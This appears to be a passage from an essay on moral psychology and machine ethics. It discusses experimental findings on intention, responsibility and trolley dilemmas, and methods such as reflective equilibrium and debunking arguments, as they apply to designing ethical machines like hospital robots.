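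If people give the verdicts in answer to different questions, a designer has no inconsistency to remove, but the machine has to work out which question someone is asking. A manager who asks whether the nurse was responsible may want to know whether she could have prevented what happened or whether to punish her.

Nichols and Knobe also told 19 people about the conflicting results and asked which claim they agreed with more. Ten kept the general claim that nobody in Universe A can be responsible, and nine kept the judgment that Bill is. A sample this small is weak evidence about the public as a whole, but it gives a designer no reason to expect that people will agree on how to resolve the conflict once they know about it.

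### The chairman who did not care

The concept of intention raises a similar problem. Suppose the vice-president of a company tells the chairman that a new program will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the program, and it harms the environment. Did the chairman harm the environment intentionally?

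In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story. In both, a company chairman approves a new program to increase profits, knowing how it will affect the environment and saying he doesn't care. The program harms the environment in one version and helps it in the other. Of those who read about the harm, 82 percent said the chairman caused it intentionally, but only 23 percent of those who read about the help said he helped intentionally. Researchers call this asymmetry the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect.

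A second experiment, with 42 people, replaced the company with an army. A lieutenant wants to capture a hill and doesn't care what happens to his soldiers. When his order put them in the line of fire, 77 percent said he did so intentionally, compared with 30 percent when it took them out of it. Across the two experiments, people gave the men an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the side effect was bad, but only 1.4 for praise when it was good. Knobe suggested that this difference may explain the different answers about intention.

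Many Labs 2, a 2018 project in which laboratories around the world repeated well-known psychology experiments, tested the chairman story on nearly 8,000 people and replicated the finding. The difference was about 1.75 standard deviations, larger than in the original experiment and more than twice the size psychologists conventionally call large.

People who give both answers are inconsistent only if intention depends entirely on what is in the chairman's mind. Many philosophers had assumed it does. Alfred Mele had gone further and argued that nobody ever brings about a side effect intentionally, but he withdrew the claim after reading an early version of Knobe's paper.

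*The Knobe Effect*, a review of the debate, divides the explanations into those that appeal to people's concept of intentional action and those that do not. Frederick Adams and Annie Steadman gave one of the second kind. They argued that people say the chairman harmed the environment "intentionally" to convey that he deserves blame, since saying that he did not harm it intentionally would sound like an excuse. Knobe reports in a reply that they accept that people talk this way and question only what this reveals about the concept.

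In *Person as scientist, person as moralist*, Knobe defends the view that moral judgment is part of how people understand intention. He proposes that people compare the chairman's attitude with the one they would expect him to have. Most people would be reluctant to harm the environment and glad to help it, so a chairman who doesn't care seems unusually willing to harm it and unusually unwilling to help it. Similarly, a drink at room temperature is cold for coffee but warm for beer. If this is right, the answers people give about the chairman are consistent, because they all follow from a single rule that includes a moral standard.

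These explanations have different consequences for a machine that investigates accidents. If Adams and Steadman are right, it should treat a witness's statement that "she did it intentionally" as partly an accusation, and record separately what she knew and wanted. If Knobe is right, a machine that works out what someone intended before deciding whether they did wrong will often disagree with people, who make some of the moral judgment first. A designer could copy the human order, but the machine would risk counting the harm twice, once in calling it intentional and again in blaming the chairman more because it was intentional.

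### Stable intuitions that contradict one another

Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, uses free will to explain how people can have inconsistent intuitions without ever changing their minds. He describes three claims that a person might find intuitively true at the same time:

1. Genes and environment completely explain all human behaviour.
2. Behaviour that genes and environment completely explain is not free.
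3. Some human behaviour is free.

These claims can't all be true, but someone could believe each of them for decades, either without noticing the conflict or while studying it.

Knobe finds the same structure in the problem of moral luck. Suppose two drivers are equally careless, and one kills a child who happens to run into the road. Many people think that driver deserves much more blame than the other, who deserves little, but they also think luck alone can't affect how much blame someone deserves.

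He interprets framing effects in this way too. In the disease problem, he says, the safe program feels right to him when the outcomes are described as people saved, and the gamble feels right when they are described as deaths, but he also feels that the right answer can't depend on the description. All three intuitions persist when he thinks about the problem. He compares them to a visual illusion that persists even after the viewer recognizes it, and suggests that framing effects might even be an extreme form of stability.

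Repeated questioning can average out random drift in someone's judgments, but if she has stable, conflicting intuitions about Bill and Universe A, asking her a hundred times will only confirm that she has both. Researchers could distinguish random drift from stable conflict by giving the same people each version of a case twice, some weeks apart. If Knobe is right, people should contradict themselves between versions but give the same answer each time they see the same version.

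Knobe's picture can't account for everything. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that some verdicts on the same dilemmas reversed within a week. A conflict between two stable intuitions could explain some of these reversals, if people happen to attend to one intuition on one day and the other a week later. In a reply to a commenter, Knobe says the important question is whether people can feel both intuitions at once, or enter a way of thinking that temporarily hides one of them.

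### John, the bee and the spilled milk

Bello and Bringsjord's case study concerns people's intuitions about the self and what it causes. Knobe and Nichols argue that these intuitions vary because people have several ideas of what a self is. A person's self might be his whole body, only his mental states, or what Knobe and Nichols call an executive, which stands apart from those states and decides what to do about them. For example, a man might long to be a famous guitarist but have terrible stage fright. On the executive view, the longing and the fright are both parts of his situation, and he himself is whatever chooses between them.

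Knobe and Nichols predicted that people think of the self as an executive when they look closely at a single movement, and count more as part of the self when they consider a wider scene. To test this, they told 41 students that a bee lands next to John and his hand either withdraws or trembles because he is afraid of bees. Some students rated whether John caused his hand to move. The others read that the movement also knocked over a glass of milk, and rated whether John caused the milk to spill. The table shows the average ratings, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree).

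| What John's hand does | John caused his hand to move | John caused the milk to spill |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraws, presumably by choice | 6.10 | 4.95 |
| Trembles | 3.95 | 5.48 |

Whether John's hand withdrew or trembled strongly affected people's judgments about the movement but had little effect on their judgments about the milk. Another experiment had a stranger result. In it, John has a nerve disease, his arm twitches, and he knocks a glass to the floor with a loud crash. People tended to deny that John caused his arm to twitch (average rating 2.0) but tended to agree that he caused the noise (4.8), even though he caused the noise only through the twitch.

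Knobe and Nichols conclude that people switch between ideas of the self, and say they know of no other explanation for the full pattern. But a simpler explanation may work. "John caused his hand to move" could be an awkward way of saying that he moved it, which people would deny if his hand trembled. "John caused the milk to spill" doesn't suggest that he did it on purpose. If so, "caused" suggests different things in the two sentences, and people may have the same idea of John throughout. The bee experiment also doesn't fit the theory perfectly. The rating of 3.95 for the trembling hand is almost exactly neutral, and the theory doesn't explain why, when John withdrew his hand, people were less sure that he caused the spill than that he caused the movement.

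To model this kind of variation, Bello and Bringsjord added constraints based on psychological distance to an existing model of mindreading. The theory of psychological distance holds that people think more abstractly about things that seem further away in time, space or social relation. This could explain the difference between the movement and the milk. An observer who thinks closely about John works out what he fears and what he is trying to do, which makes it easy to separate John from his fear. A more distant observer doesn't consider those details and just thinks of John. Bello and Bringsjord presented their results as initial, and hoped that this kind of work would help researchers interpret such data more systematically.

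A model could accurately predict people's answers even if those answers were wrong, just as it could predict how unequal the Müller-Lyer lines look even though they are the same length. Suppose a frightened nurse's hand shakes and she drops a vial. A robot that reproduced people's answers might say that she didn't cause her hand to shake but did cause the vial to break. The model would explain why her colleagues say both things, but the hospital would still have to decide whether to hold her responsible.

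An explanation can help with that decision if it identifies an influence that is clearly irrelevant. How far away an accident seems to an observer has nothing to do with who caused it. If distance changes the verdict, then it has improperly influenced at least one of the verdicts. Investigators could have everyone judge accidents from the same distance, but they would still need an argument for choosing that distance.

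People may not extend the executive idea of the self to machines. Knobe and Nichols asked 43 students about a man and a computer that could each stop an experiment from giving a rat electric shocks by moving a hand. All of the man's desires and thoughts were against moving his hand, and all of the computer's software directed it not to move its hand. The students rated the possibility that the man would move his hand anyway at 4.85 out of 7, compared with 2.48 for the computer. A patient may therefore not believe a robot that says it had a choice, even if its decision process closely resembled a human one. *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* rejects this contrast, arguing that people, too, can weigh reasons and choose without having a self separate from the mental processes involved.

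### Words that may have no coherent meaning

In "Moral Incoherentism" (2008), the philosopher Don Loeb raised the more general possibility that moral words have contradictory meanings. People often talk as if moral questions have answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion, for example when they say that slavery was wrong even where everybody approved of it. They also talk as if some moral questions are for each person or culture to decide. If both commitments are part of what moral words mean, an act could be wrong only if its wrongness both did and did not depend on what people think, which is impossible.

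1. If the meaning of a word includes requirements that nothing could meet together, the word applies to nothing.
2. The meaning of ordinary moral words includes such requirements.
3. Therefore, ordinary moral words apply to nothing.

Loeb offered the second line as a hypothesis for research into how people use moral words. If it were true, "torture is wrong" would not describe torture, however strongly people felt about it.

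The main reply is that people can have conflicting beliefs about something without those beliefs being part of what the word for it means. People once disagreed about whether whales were fish, but both sides were talking about whales. Similarly, two people who disagree about whether morality depends on culture can both be talking about wrongness, and at least one of them is mistaken. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord replied along these lines in the volume where Loeb's paper appeared. Michael Gill conceded more in the same volume, allowing that people may treat morality as objective in some areas of life and relative in others. But he denied that this makes their moral talk incoherent, because the two commitments may never apply to the same judgment.

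These replies don't refute Loeb's hypothesis, but they make it much harder to establish. If a survey found that people say conflicting things about morality, their answers would look the same whether the conflict was in the meaning of "wrong" or only in their beliefs about it.

If Loeb is right, a machine designed to avoid wrongdoing in the ordinary sense has nothing to avoid. A designer who starts from an ethical theory would have the same problem if the theory uses moral words in their ordinary sense. She could give "wrong" a new and consistent definition, but would then have to explain why anyone should care whether an act is wrong in her sense. An engineer who only wants to predict what people will call wrong would not have this problem.

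## Which of two conflicting intuitions to give up

Someone who approves of throwing the switch, condemns pushing the man off the footbridge and sees no relevant difference between the two acts must be wrong about something. She can't work out by logic alone which of the three judgments to drop. She can accept pushing the man, condemn throwing the switch, or keep both verdicts and look for a difference she has missed.

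Philosophers have done all of these. *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker, 2009) describes two of them. Peter Singer, an Australian utilitarian, holds that the cases do not differ in any morally relevant way and that people should ignore their reaction to the push. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who introduced the term "trolley problem", concluded in 2008 that a bystander may not turn the trolley after all, although its driver may. Many deontologists keep both verdicts.

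A designer who treats people's judgments as evidence of what is right needs a way to choose between judgments that conflict. She could adjust principles and judgments until they fit together, discredit one judgment by showing how it arose, or present people with similar cases side by side and see which judgment they keep.

### Adjusting principles and verdicts until they fit

The American philosopher John Rawls described a method of mutual adjustment in a 1951 paper, and in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he called its end point reflective equilibrium. A person who follows it goes through these steps:

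1. She collects her considered judgments, which are the ones she makes confidently when she is calm, informed and has nothing to gain from the answer.
2. She looks for principles that would produce those judgments.
3. Where a principle conflicts with a judgment, she revises whichever she finds less credible.
4. She repeats this until her principles and judgments fit together.

In the method called reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts her moral judgments and principles until they fit together. She may revise any of them, including judgments she was sure of at the start. The American philosopher Norman Daniels distinguished a narrow version of the method, which is limited to her own judgments and the principles that fit them, from a wide one. In the wide version she also considers rival principles, the arguments for them, and background theories about matters such as human psychology.

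The method starts well on the trolley cases. "Save the most lives" conflicts with her verdict on the push, and "never kill" conflicts with her verdict on the switch. "Never use someone's death as a means" fits both. Then she hears about the Loop case, in which the side track curves back to the main one, so the trolley would still reach the five if the single man's body didn't stop it. If she thinks a bystander may throw that switch, she has to amend her principle again. Berker recounts that philosophers have found awkward variants for nearly every proposed principle, that the principles have become more elaborate, and that many people have given up and moved on to other topics.

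The third step also leaves much to her. Lerner and Leslie (2013) describe a dispute between generalists, who by default keep a principle when it conflicts with a verdict on a case, and particularists, who keep the verdict. They argue against generalism using research on how people generalise. People often accept false statements such as "all ducks lay eggs", although only female ducks do. Someone who accepts "always save the most lives" may have made the same sort of mistake, and her reaction to the push would then expose it.

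An old objection is that the method can systematise prejudice. A calm and well-informed slave owner could be confident that slavery was acceptable, find principles that fit, and reach equilibrium without doubting it. Singer, who debated the method with Rawls in the 1970s, argued in a 2005 paper, "Ethics and Intuitions", that if intuitions like the one about the push are untrustworthy, a method of building theories to fit them is misguided. According to Berker, the philosopher Folke Tersman replied that the wide version can take evidence of unreliability into account. That seems right. Someone who learns that fear or self-interest produced one of her judgments has a reason to drop it at the third step, though her decision then depends mostly on the evidence about where the judgment came from.

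People can also reach different equilibria. Singer, Thomson and the deontologist who condemns using people as means could each hold principles and verdicts that fit together perfectly. Rawls left open whether everyone would reach the same equilibrium. A machine built on any of these three would be consistent, so a designer can't choose between them on consistency alone.

### Discrediting a verdict by its origin

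An interviewer learns that she gives identical job applications lower marks when the name at the top is foreign. She should stop relying on the low marks she gave candidates with foreign names, although some of them may be weak. This is a debunking argument, which challenges a belief by showing that something irrelevant produced it. *Debunking Moral Beliefs*, which uses research on implicit bias as its example, explains that such an argument shows that a belief is unjustified rather than false, so the person should withhold judgment.

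Singer and Greene argue that the intuition about the push has a similar flaw. For most of human history, Singer says, people lived in small groups and could only be violent at close quarters, by hitting, pushing or strangling. They developed strong emotional reactions to that kind of violence, but not to killing someone by throwing a railway switch. In Singer's view, it can't matter morally whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago or became possible two hundred years ago.

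Evidence suggests that how someone is killed affects whether people approve of the killing. In *Pushing moral buttons* (2009), Greene and colleagues studied "personal force", which is present when the killer's own muscles produce the force that strikes the victim. Greene reports in his lecture slides, *Human Morality Features and Bugs*, that 31 percent of people approved of pushing the man off the footbridge, but 63 percent approved of dropping him through a trapdoor with a switch. Personal force affected approval when the killer used the victim as a means, but made little difference when the death was a side effect.

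Berker sets out the argument that Singer and Greene build on evidence of this kind. In slightly simpler words, it runs:

1. The emotional process behind deontological intuitions responds to how personal a harm is.
2. How personal a harm is makes no moral difference.
3. Therefore, this process responds to something morally irrelevant.
4. Therefore, deontological intuitions deserve no weight, unlike consequentialist ones.

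Berker first rejects three cruder arguments against deontological intuitions. The first is that they come from emotion, while consequentialist intuitions come from reasoning. This counts against them only if there is some reason to think emotions are bad guides to morality, and many philosophers think they are good ones. The second is that emotional reactions are mental shortcuts and therefore unreliable. Psychologists can show that a shortcut goes wrong in probability problems because they know the right answer, but in ethics people disagree about the right answer. Sunstein, in *Is Deontology a Heuristic*, thinks deontological judgment may well be a shortcut that usually works and sometimes fails, but accepts that psychology can't rule out that deontology is correct. The third is that deontological intuitions evolved for a world that no longer exists, but evolution also shaped consequentialist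 intuitions and the ability to do mathematics.

The first of Berker's four objections to the better argument is that nobody has established its first premise, because nobody has worked out exactly what deontological intuitions respond to. Greene originally proposed that they respond to harms that one person directly inflicts on another, rather than harms caused by redirecting an existing threat. The philosopher Frances Kamm had already invented a counterexample to a very similar idea, and Greene later conceded that his account was "clearly wrong". Berker also doubts the later account based on personal force. The researchers didn't check whether people would approve of forcing the man off the bridge with a knife, or tricking him into stepping backwards. They found that participants who doubted the push would save the five were more likely to condemn it, so part of the difference in how those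 participants judged the cases may have been a sensible response to risk.

A newer experiment supports this objection. In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2018) used a switch in both cases, so nobody had to push anyone and muscle power can't explain a difference in the answers. Of the people who read about only one case, 75.5 percent said they would divert the trolley to save three, but only 41 percent said they would drop a man through a trapdoor to save five.

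Berker's second objection is that the second premise may stop looking plausible once we describe the feature correctly. Almost everyone agrees that it makes no moral difference whether a killer uses his hands or a machine, but far fewer would say the same about whether he uses his victim as a means. Berker's third objection is that the conclusion goes further than the premises allow. A deontologist can reply that consequentialist intuitions fail to respond to something relevant, such as the fact that the lives being added up belong to separate people.

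He considers his fourth objection the most important. The second premise is itself a moral intuition, as Greene and Singer both admit, and once it is accepted, the brain scans add nothing to the argument. If personal force is morally irrelevant, a verdict that depends on it is suspect no matter which part of the brain produced it.

Berker is right about the brain scans, but every argument for a moral conclusion needs a moral premise. The argument should be judged by whether people accept that premise more readily than the verdict it is supposed to overturn. In the case of personal force, they do. At least 32 percent of the people in Greene's figures would condemn the push but accept the trapdoor, and they should give little weight to that difference. The argument doesn't apply to the 37 percent who condemn the trapdoor too. It also doesn't show that the push is right. Someone whose verdict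 on the push has been discredited has no verdict on it unless she can derive one from her approval of the switch, and for that she still needs to believe that the two cases have no relevant difference.

Greene (2014), in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. He argues that automatic emotional reactions work well on problems that people's genes, culture or own experience have prepared them for. It would take a miracle for these reactions to work well on problems nobody has met before, so people should rely more on conscious reasoning there. This argument doesn't depend on listing irrelevant features. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, a critique of Greene's idea of unfamiliarity, explains how the argument is supposed to favour consequentialism. Greene's dual-process theory links consequentialist judgments with reasoning,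 so people should trust those judgments more when a problem is unfamiliar.

It is hard to say whether the footbridge case is a familiar or an unfamiliar problem. Hardly anyone has had to stop a runaway trolley, but shoving a person to his death is a very old form of violence, and the emotional reaction to it has had a long time to improve. The link between reasoning and consequentialism is also weaker than the argument requires. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports a study in which thinking about reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but had no effect on their sensitivity to consequences.

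Greene's advice is more useful for problems that really are new, such as how a hospital should use a robot that can hear every conversation on the ward. But the designer may not have strong intuitions about those problems to debunk.

### Putting one case beside another

People often settle moral disagreements by comparing cases, without mentioning a principle or anyone's evolutionary history. Suppose a woman complains that her brother read her messages, and her friend reminds her that she read her daughter's diary last year and saw nothing wrong with it. The woman can reply that her daughter was twelve and in danger, take back the complaint, or admit that she shouldn't have read the diary. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar described this kind of exchange in 2012 and called it moral consistency reasoning. It relies on the like-cases principle, and the person who changes her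 mind usually gives up the verdict she holds less firmly.

For the trolley cases, this predicts that people will give up the weaker verdict. The order effects described earlier suggest that the weaker verdict is their approval of flipping the switch.

Barak-Corren and colleagues presented people with both cases at once. One group of participants imagined standing between two railway tracks. On the left, a switch would drop a man through a trapdoor and save five workers. On the right, another switch would divert a trolley, killing one worker and saving three. They could do nothing, or use one switch, but did not have time to use both. Each option fits a different principle: dropping the man saves the most lives, diverting the trolley avoids using anyone as a means, and doing nothing avoids killing.

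Support for diverting the trolley was 75.5 percent among people who saw that case alone, but 18 percent among people who saw both cases. Most of that difference doesn't require anyone to change their mind. When dropping the man is the only case, 41 percent would do it. If they would all divert the trolley too, but would choose to drop the man when they can do only one because that saves more people, then 34.5 percent would divert but not drop, and 24.5 percent would do neither. The table compares those shares with the choices people actually made.

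| Choice when both cases appear together | Deaths in total | Percentage expected from the separate answers | Percentage who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the man | 4 | 41 | 45 |
| Divert the trolley | 6 | 34.5 | 18 |
| Do nothing | 8 | 24.5 | 37 |

Comparison roughly halved the share of people who distinguished between the two ways of killing, and the share choosing to do nothing rose by most of that difference. The second experiment asked some people what they would do and others what they should do. By the same calculation, the share who distinguished fell from 46 to 23 percent for "would" and from 35 to 19 percent for "should". The groups were fairly small and contained different people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the share fell by about half all three times.

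It is less clear that people became more consistent, although the title of Barak-Corren and colleagues' paper suggests they did. Someone who diverts the trolley but won't push a man in front of it, because that would use him as a means, is as consistent as someone who saves the most lives in both cases. Barak-Corren and colleagues point out that few people can state the means principle. In earlier research, a large majority of people who judged such cases differently couldn't justify the difference, and only a small minority clearly appealed to the principle. Comparing cases may therefore favour principles that are easy to put into words, whether or not they are correct.

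In the second experiment, the researchers asked participants to choose again without their first option. Of the 62 who had done nothing, 37 then dropped the man and 20 diverted the trolley, so those who did nothing had not necessarily become firm believers in never killing. The researchers accept that some may have done nothing because the choice was unpleasant.

In a third experiment, people who judged the two acts separately rated how moral their own behaviour would be on a scale from 1 to 10. Diverting averaged 6.0 and dropping 5.0. People who compared the acts directly thought dropping slightly better, by 0.45 on a scale from −5 to 5. *Moral preference reversals* treats such results as violations of procedure invariance, the rule that equivalent ways of asking a question should get the same answer. If the ways of asking are equivalent, at least one is misleading people, but the reversal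 doesn't show which.

A conflict between a case and a principle can also weaken people's belief in the principle. *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) used the Transplant dilemma, in which a surgeon could kill one patient and use his organs to save five. Nearly everyone thinks this is wrong, yet most people also agree that in matters of life and death one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Participants judged several stories and then rated their agreement with that principle. Those whose last story was Transplant agreed with it less than those whose last story had nothing to do with morality. The difference was 0.79 standard deviations immediately afterwards and 0.59 about six hours later.

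In a second experiment, the researchers asked some participants about the principle only after the delay, so that they had no earlier rating to repeat. A randomly chosen Transplant reader from this group had a 67 percent chance of agreeing less with the principle than a randomly chosen reader of the other story. The chance was 82 percent when participants answered immediately.

Participants kept the verdict and weakened the principle, as particularists recommend. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's results make this unsurprising, since people reversed their verdicts on Transplant less often than on any of the other five dilemmas. But only about a third of participants in each experiment came back for the second part. Their ratings had not differed reliably from those of the people who dropped out, though the groups were small, about 30 people in most comparisons. Six hours is also short compared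 with the week in which so many other judgments changed.

Horne and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may not have thought of killing when they first read "whatever means necessary". For them, the dilemma clarified what the principle meant, and they may never have held the belief they seemed to abandon. Designers still have a good reason to show people hard cases before asking whether they accept a rule, because agreement with a rule is poor evidence of what people think if they reject it as soon as they see what it permits.

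### Intuitions as cheap substitutes for an agreement

All these methods would be easier to use with an account of what moral intuitions are for. Levine, Chater and colleagues propose one in *Resource-rational contractualism*. They start from the idea, common in several sciences, that morality helps people with conflicting interests live together. Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would negotiate an arrangement that leaves each of them better off. In practice that takes far too long, so people use shortcuts that usually lead to roughly the same arrangement.

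Game theorists have a standard way to predict such an arrangement, the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division that maximizes the product of the two people's gains. Suppose two people have to share ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. A utilitarian who counts dollars as well-being gives all ten to the second person, for a total of $20. The first person would not agree to that. The bargaining solution gives each of them five tokens, because $5 times $10 is 50, the highest product possible. The total is $15, but Levine and colleagues suspect that most people would find this division fairer.

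Levine and colleagues' theory allows two kinds of shortcut. People can agree on a rule once and reuse it, as fishermen do when they set limits on a shared fishery. Or they can imagine how a negotiation would go instead of holding one. Both rules against certain acts and calculations of everyone's welfare would then approximate the same ideal. Levine and colleagues do not claim that the theory accounts for all of moral psychology.

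If moral intuitions are shortcuts to what the people concerned would agree to, an intuition is wrong when it departs from that agreement, and some errors are to be expected. A rule that saves a lot of time and gives the right answer in 95 cases out of 100 may be well worth having. A conflict between two intuitions would be a sign that at least one shortcut doesn't suit the case, and that somebody should work out more carefully what the people concerned would agree to. A machine could perhaps do more of that work than a nurse in the middle of a shift.

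What people would agree to in the trolley cases depends on who is at risk and what they know when they agree. Suppose six railway workers don't know which of them will be alone on the side track. A rule that lets a bystander throw the switch cuts each worker's chance of dying in the accident from five in six to one in six, so all of them should accept it. In Greene's wording, the man on the footbridge is a stranger. He gains little from a rule that protects railway workers at his expense, so he and other pedestrians would probably refuse it. This would justify both common verdicts without appealing to muscular force or to the use of a person as a means. But if people make the agreement after learning where they are standing, the man on the side track would refuse as well. And in the experiment by Barak-Corren and colleagues, the man above the trapdoor was a worker like the others, yet people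 were still much less willing to kill him.

Whoever applies the theory therefore has to decide who takes part in the imagined negotiation and what they know. Bargaining power is also a problem, because a person who will go hungry without a deal has to accept worse terms than one who can walk away. Levine and colleagues note that many people think those with no bargaining power still have basic rights. A designer who adds those rights is relying on a moral intuition to go beyond what selfish bargainers would agree to.

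### Correcting judgments before a machine uses them

Greene says in his slides that designers who trust people's intuitions will get the flaws along with the strengths, but that people will be unhappy if designers reject those intuitions. Some philosophers have proposed correcting these intuitive judgments first and building the machine on the result.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg made such a proposal in *How AI Can AID Bioethics* (2021), with kidney transplants as their test case. They would find out which features of patients people think should count, model how people choose between patients, and then correct the model for ignorance, confusion and bias. If people say that race should not matter, but their choices favour patients of one race, a programmer can remove the influence of race from the model. This procedure applies a debunking argument. It differs from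 statistically removing random noise, which a later section covers, because the bias may be perfectly stable.

Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane proposed a collective version of reflective equilibrium in the same year, with driverless cars as their example. They would use surveys of public preferences as one input to a deliberation, rather than turn them directly into policy. The people deliberating would also consider ethical principles and try to make the preferences and principles coherent with each other. They could keep some public preferences and reject others, giving the public more say on questions where reasonable people disagree than on those where ethicists largely agree.

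The obvious objection, which is Berker's applied to machines, is that programmers' own values will influence which intuitions they correct. Hardly anyone will object if a programmer removes the influence of race on who gets a kidney, but a patient's age or history of heavy drinking is more contentious. A team that thinks blame has no place in medicine will treat the drinking as a source of bias, while a team that thinks people should bear the consequences of their choices will leave it in. Both could sincerely say that they had only removed errors. Similarly, a programmer who agrees with Singer would correct people's condemnation of the push, and one who agrees with Thomson would correct their approval of the switch.

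Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg can reply that the participants themselves say what should count. This is an improvement, because it limits the programmer to correcting errors that people would recognise as their own. But it doesn't entirely remove the difficulty, because people disagree about what should count, and their views on that are also moral judgments, which wording and order may affect. Somebody must also choose which questions to ask and which cases to show together. The experiment with the two railway tracks suggests that showing people two cases at once can change what many of them choose.

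Correcting people's judgments makes sense only when a designer uses them as evidence of what is right. Correction would make a machine worse at predicting what people say, and it would hide how the nurses who have to work with the machine actually react. A designer who uses judgments as evidence has to take a position on what is relevant.

She can at least make her position visible by listing every correction and running the kidney program with and without each one. The hospital can then see which patients each correction would move up or down the list. A correction for race may need no further discussion. If the correction for drinking moves 40 patients, the hospital's ethics committee can argue about their cases and decide whether to keep the correction.

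## The reply that ethical theories do not agree either

Correcting people's judgments commits a designer to views about what is morally relevant. A critic of intuition-based design may think she should take those views from an ethical theory and leave people's judgments out altogether. Defenders answer that ethicists have no agreed theory to give her. In premises, their reply is:

1. Anyone who builds a machine on ethical theory must choose a theory.
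2. Ethicists do not agree on which theory is right.
3. If they do not agree, a designer has no better grounds for relying on any one theory than for relying on people's intuitions.
4. Therefore, ethical theory is no better a starting point than intuition.

There is good evidence for the second line. The third is much harder to defend.

### What philosophers think

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the results of the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, an online questionnaire for professional philosophers. Of the 7,685 people invited, 1,785 completed it. Respondents could accept an answer or just lean towards it, and they could endorse more than one. The table counts everyone who accepted an answer or leaned towards it.

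| Question | Answers, in percent |
|---|---|
| Which kind of ethical theory is right? | Virtue ethics 37, deontology 32, consequentialism 31, other 18 |
| Should the bystander throw the switch? | Yes 63, no 13, other 23 |
| Should the bystander push the man off the footbridge? | Yes 22, no 56, other 22 |

The answers about theories add up to more than 100 percent because about 15 percent of respondents endorsed a combination. Among all respondents, 25 percent chose only virtue ethics, 21 percent only consequentialism and 20 percent only deontology. Whichever of the three is right, at least 63 percent of these philosophers neither accepted it nor leaned towards it. A third of those who answered a separate question favoured particularism, and so doubt that general principles settle what is right.

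Philosophers agree more about trolley cases than about ethical theories, and most of them give the same two verdicts as the public. They also agree on some real issues. Eighty-two percent said that abortion in the first trimester is permissible, and 75 percent said that capital punishment is not. They were divided over food, with 48 percent saying it is permissible to eat meat, 27 percent favouring vegetarianism and 18 percent veganism. The agreement on cases is encouraging for a designer who wants to start from experts' verdicts, because people who disagree about theory may still agree on what to do.

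The comparison is rough, since the question about theories offered three answers and the trolley questions only two. Philosophers may also agree partly because they have similar politics. Of those who answered a question about economic systems, 53 percent favoured socialism and 30 percent capitalism. The survey also covers philosophers of every kind. Specialists in ethics and related fields were slightly less likely than average to respond, and specialists in metaphysics and the theory of knowledge were much more likely. Bourget and Chalmers do not offer the majority views as a guide to the truth, because they think it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on it.

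### What a designer gains by picking one theory

Suppose one company sells a utilitarian hospital robot and another sells a Kantian one. The two robots would give different answers about whether to break a promise to a patient for a small gain in total welfare. But each could give the same answer every day, however the nurse worded the question. A hospital that buys either robot gets a consistent machine, even though utilitarians and Kantians disagree. The original objection was that a system built on a theory would "do better". If that means contradicting itself less often, disagreement among ethicists does not refute the objection.

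If the aim is for machines to do what is right more often, the disagreement among ethical theories matters, but their overlap limits how much. Suppose exactly one of three theories is right and a designer picks one at random, so she has a one-in-three chance of picking the right one. All three would still condemn the nurse who read a patient's diary aloud at a party, and they overlap a great deal elsewhere. If they agree on 80 of the 100 decisions a robot has to make, and the two wrong theories give the wrong answer on the other 20, she can expect about 87 right decisions. I invented these figures. Whatever the real figure is, a defender of intuitions would need to argue that intuitions do at least as well, and pointing out that ethicists disagree doesn't do that.

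So the reply shows at most that neither starting point is better justified than the other. It gives no reason to think that people's intuitions are sound. A designer who trusts neither source could also build a machine that makes fewer decisions.

### Theories depend on intuitions too

Theories and intuitions are not independent starting points, because philosophers test theories against intuitions about cases. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, report that Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson first considered programming a machine to maximise pleasure, since that is easy to code. They soon dropped the idea because of the familiar objection that utilitarianism can require sacrificing one person for the good of many. The objection works only if people are right to think that such sacrifices are wrong. In the PhilPapers survey, half the respondents counted intuition-based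 philosophy among the most useful methods in their subject, while 29 percent rejected it.

If intuitions are too unreliable to build a machine on, the critic can't use them to refute utilitarianism, or to recommend a rival theory because it handles the cases better. But a theory can still be more reliable than the intuitions behind it. A surveyor who measures a field ten times and averages the results will usually come closer to the true length than most of her single measurements did. Similarly, a principle that fits a large number of judgments may be right in the few places where it departs from them. Averaging doesn't help if her tape has stretched, because every measurement is then wrong in the same direction, and fitting a principle to many judgments may not help if they share a bias.

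A critic could therefore accept that theories need intuitions and still prefer a machine that follows a principle to one that copies verdicts. The Andersons built something of the first kind.

### A patient who refuses a pill

A doctor has prescribed a pill for a patient to take at a particular time of day. The pill will make the patient slightly more comfortable. When the Andersons' reminder system prompts him, he refuses to take it. The system can then notify an overseer, such as the doctor, or leave him alone.

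To decide, it uses scores for three duties: not harming the patient, doing him good, and respecting his autonomy, meaning his right to decide for himself. A score of 2 means that an option fully satisfies a duty, −2 that it seriously violates it, and 0 that it does neither. Hooker and Kim work through the example with these scores:

| Option | Not harming | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
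| Notify | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | 2 |

The system subtracts one row from the other, which gives (0, 2, −4) for notifying. It then checks whether the differences are large enough to satisfy a principle that a program learned earlier.

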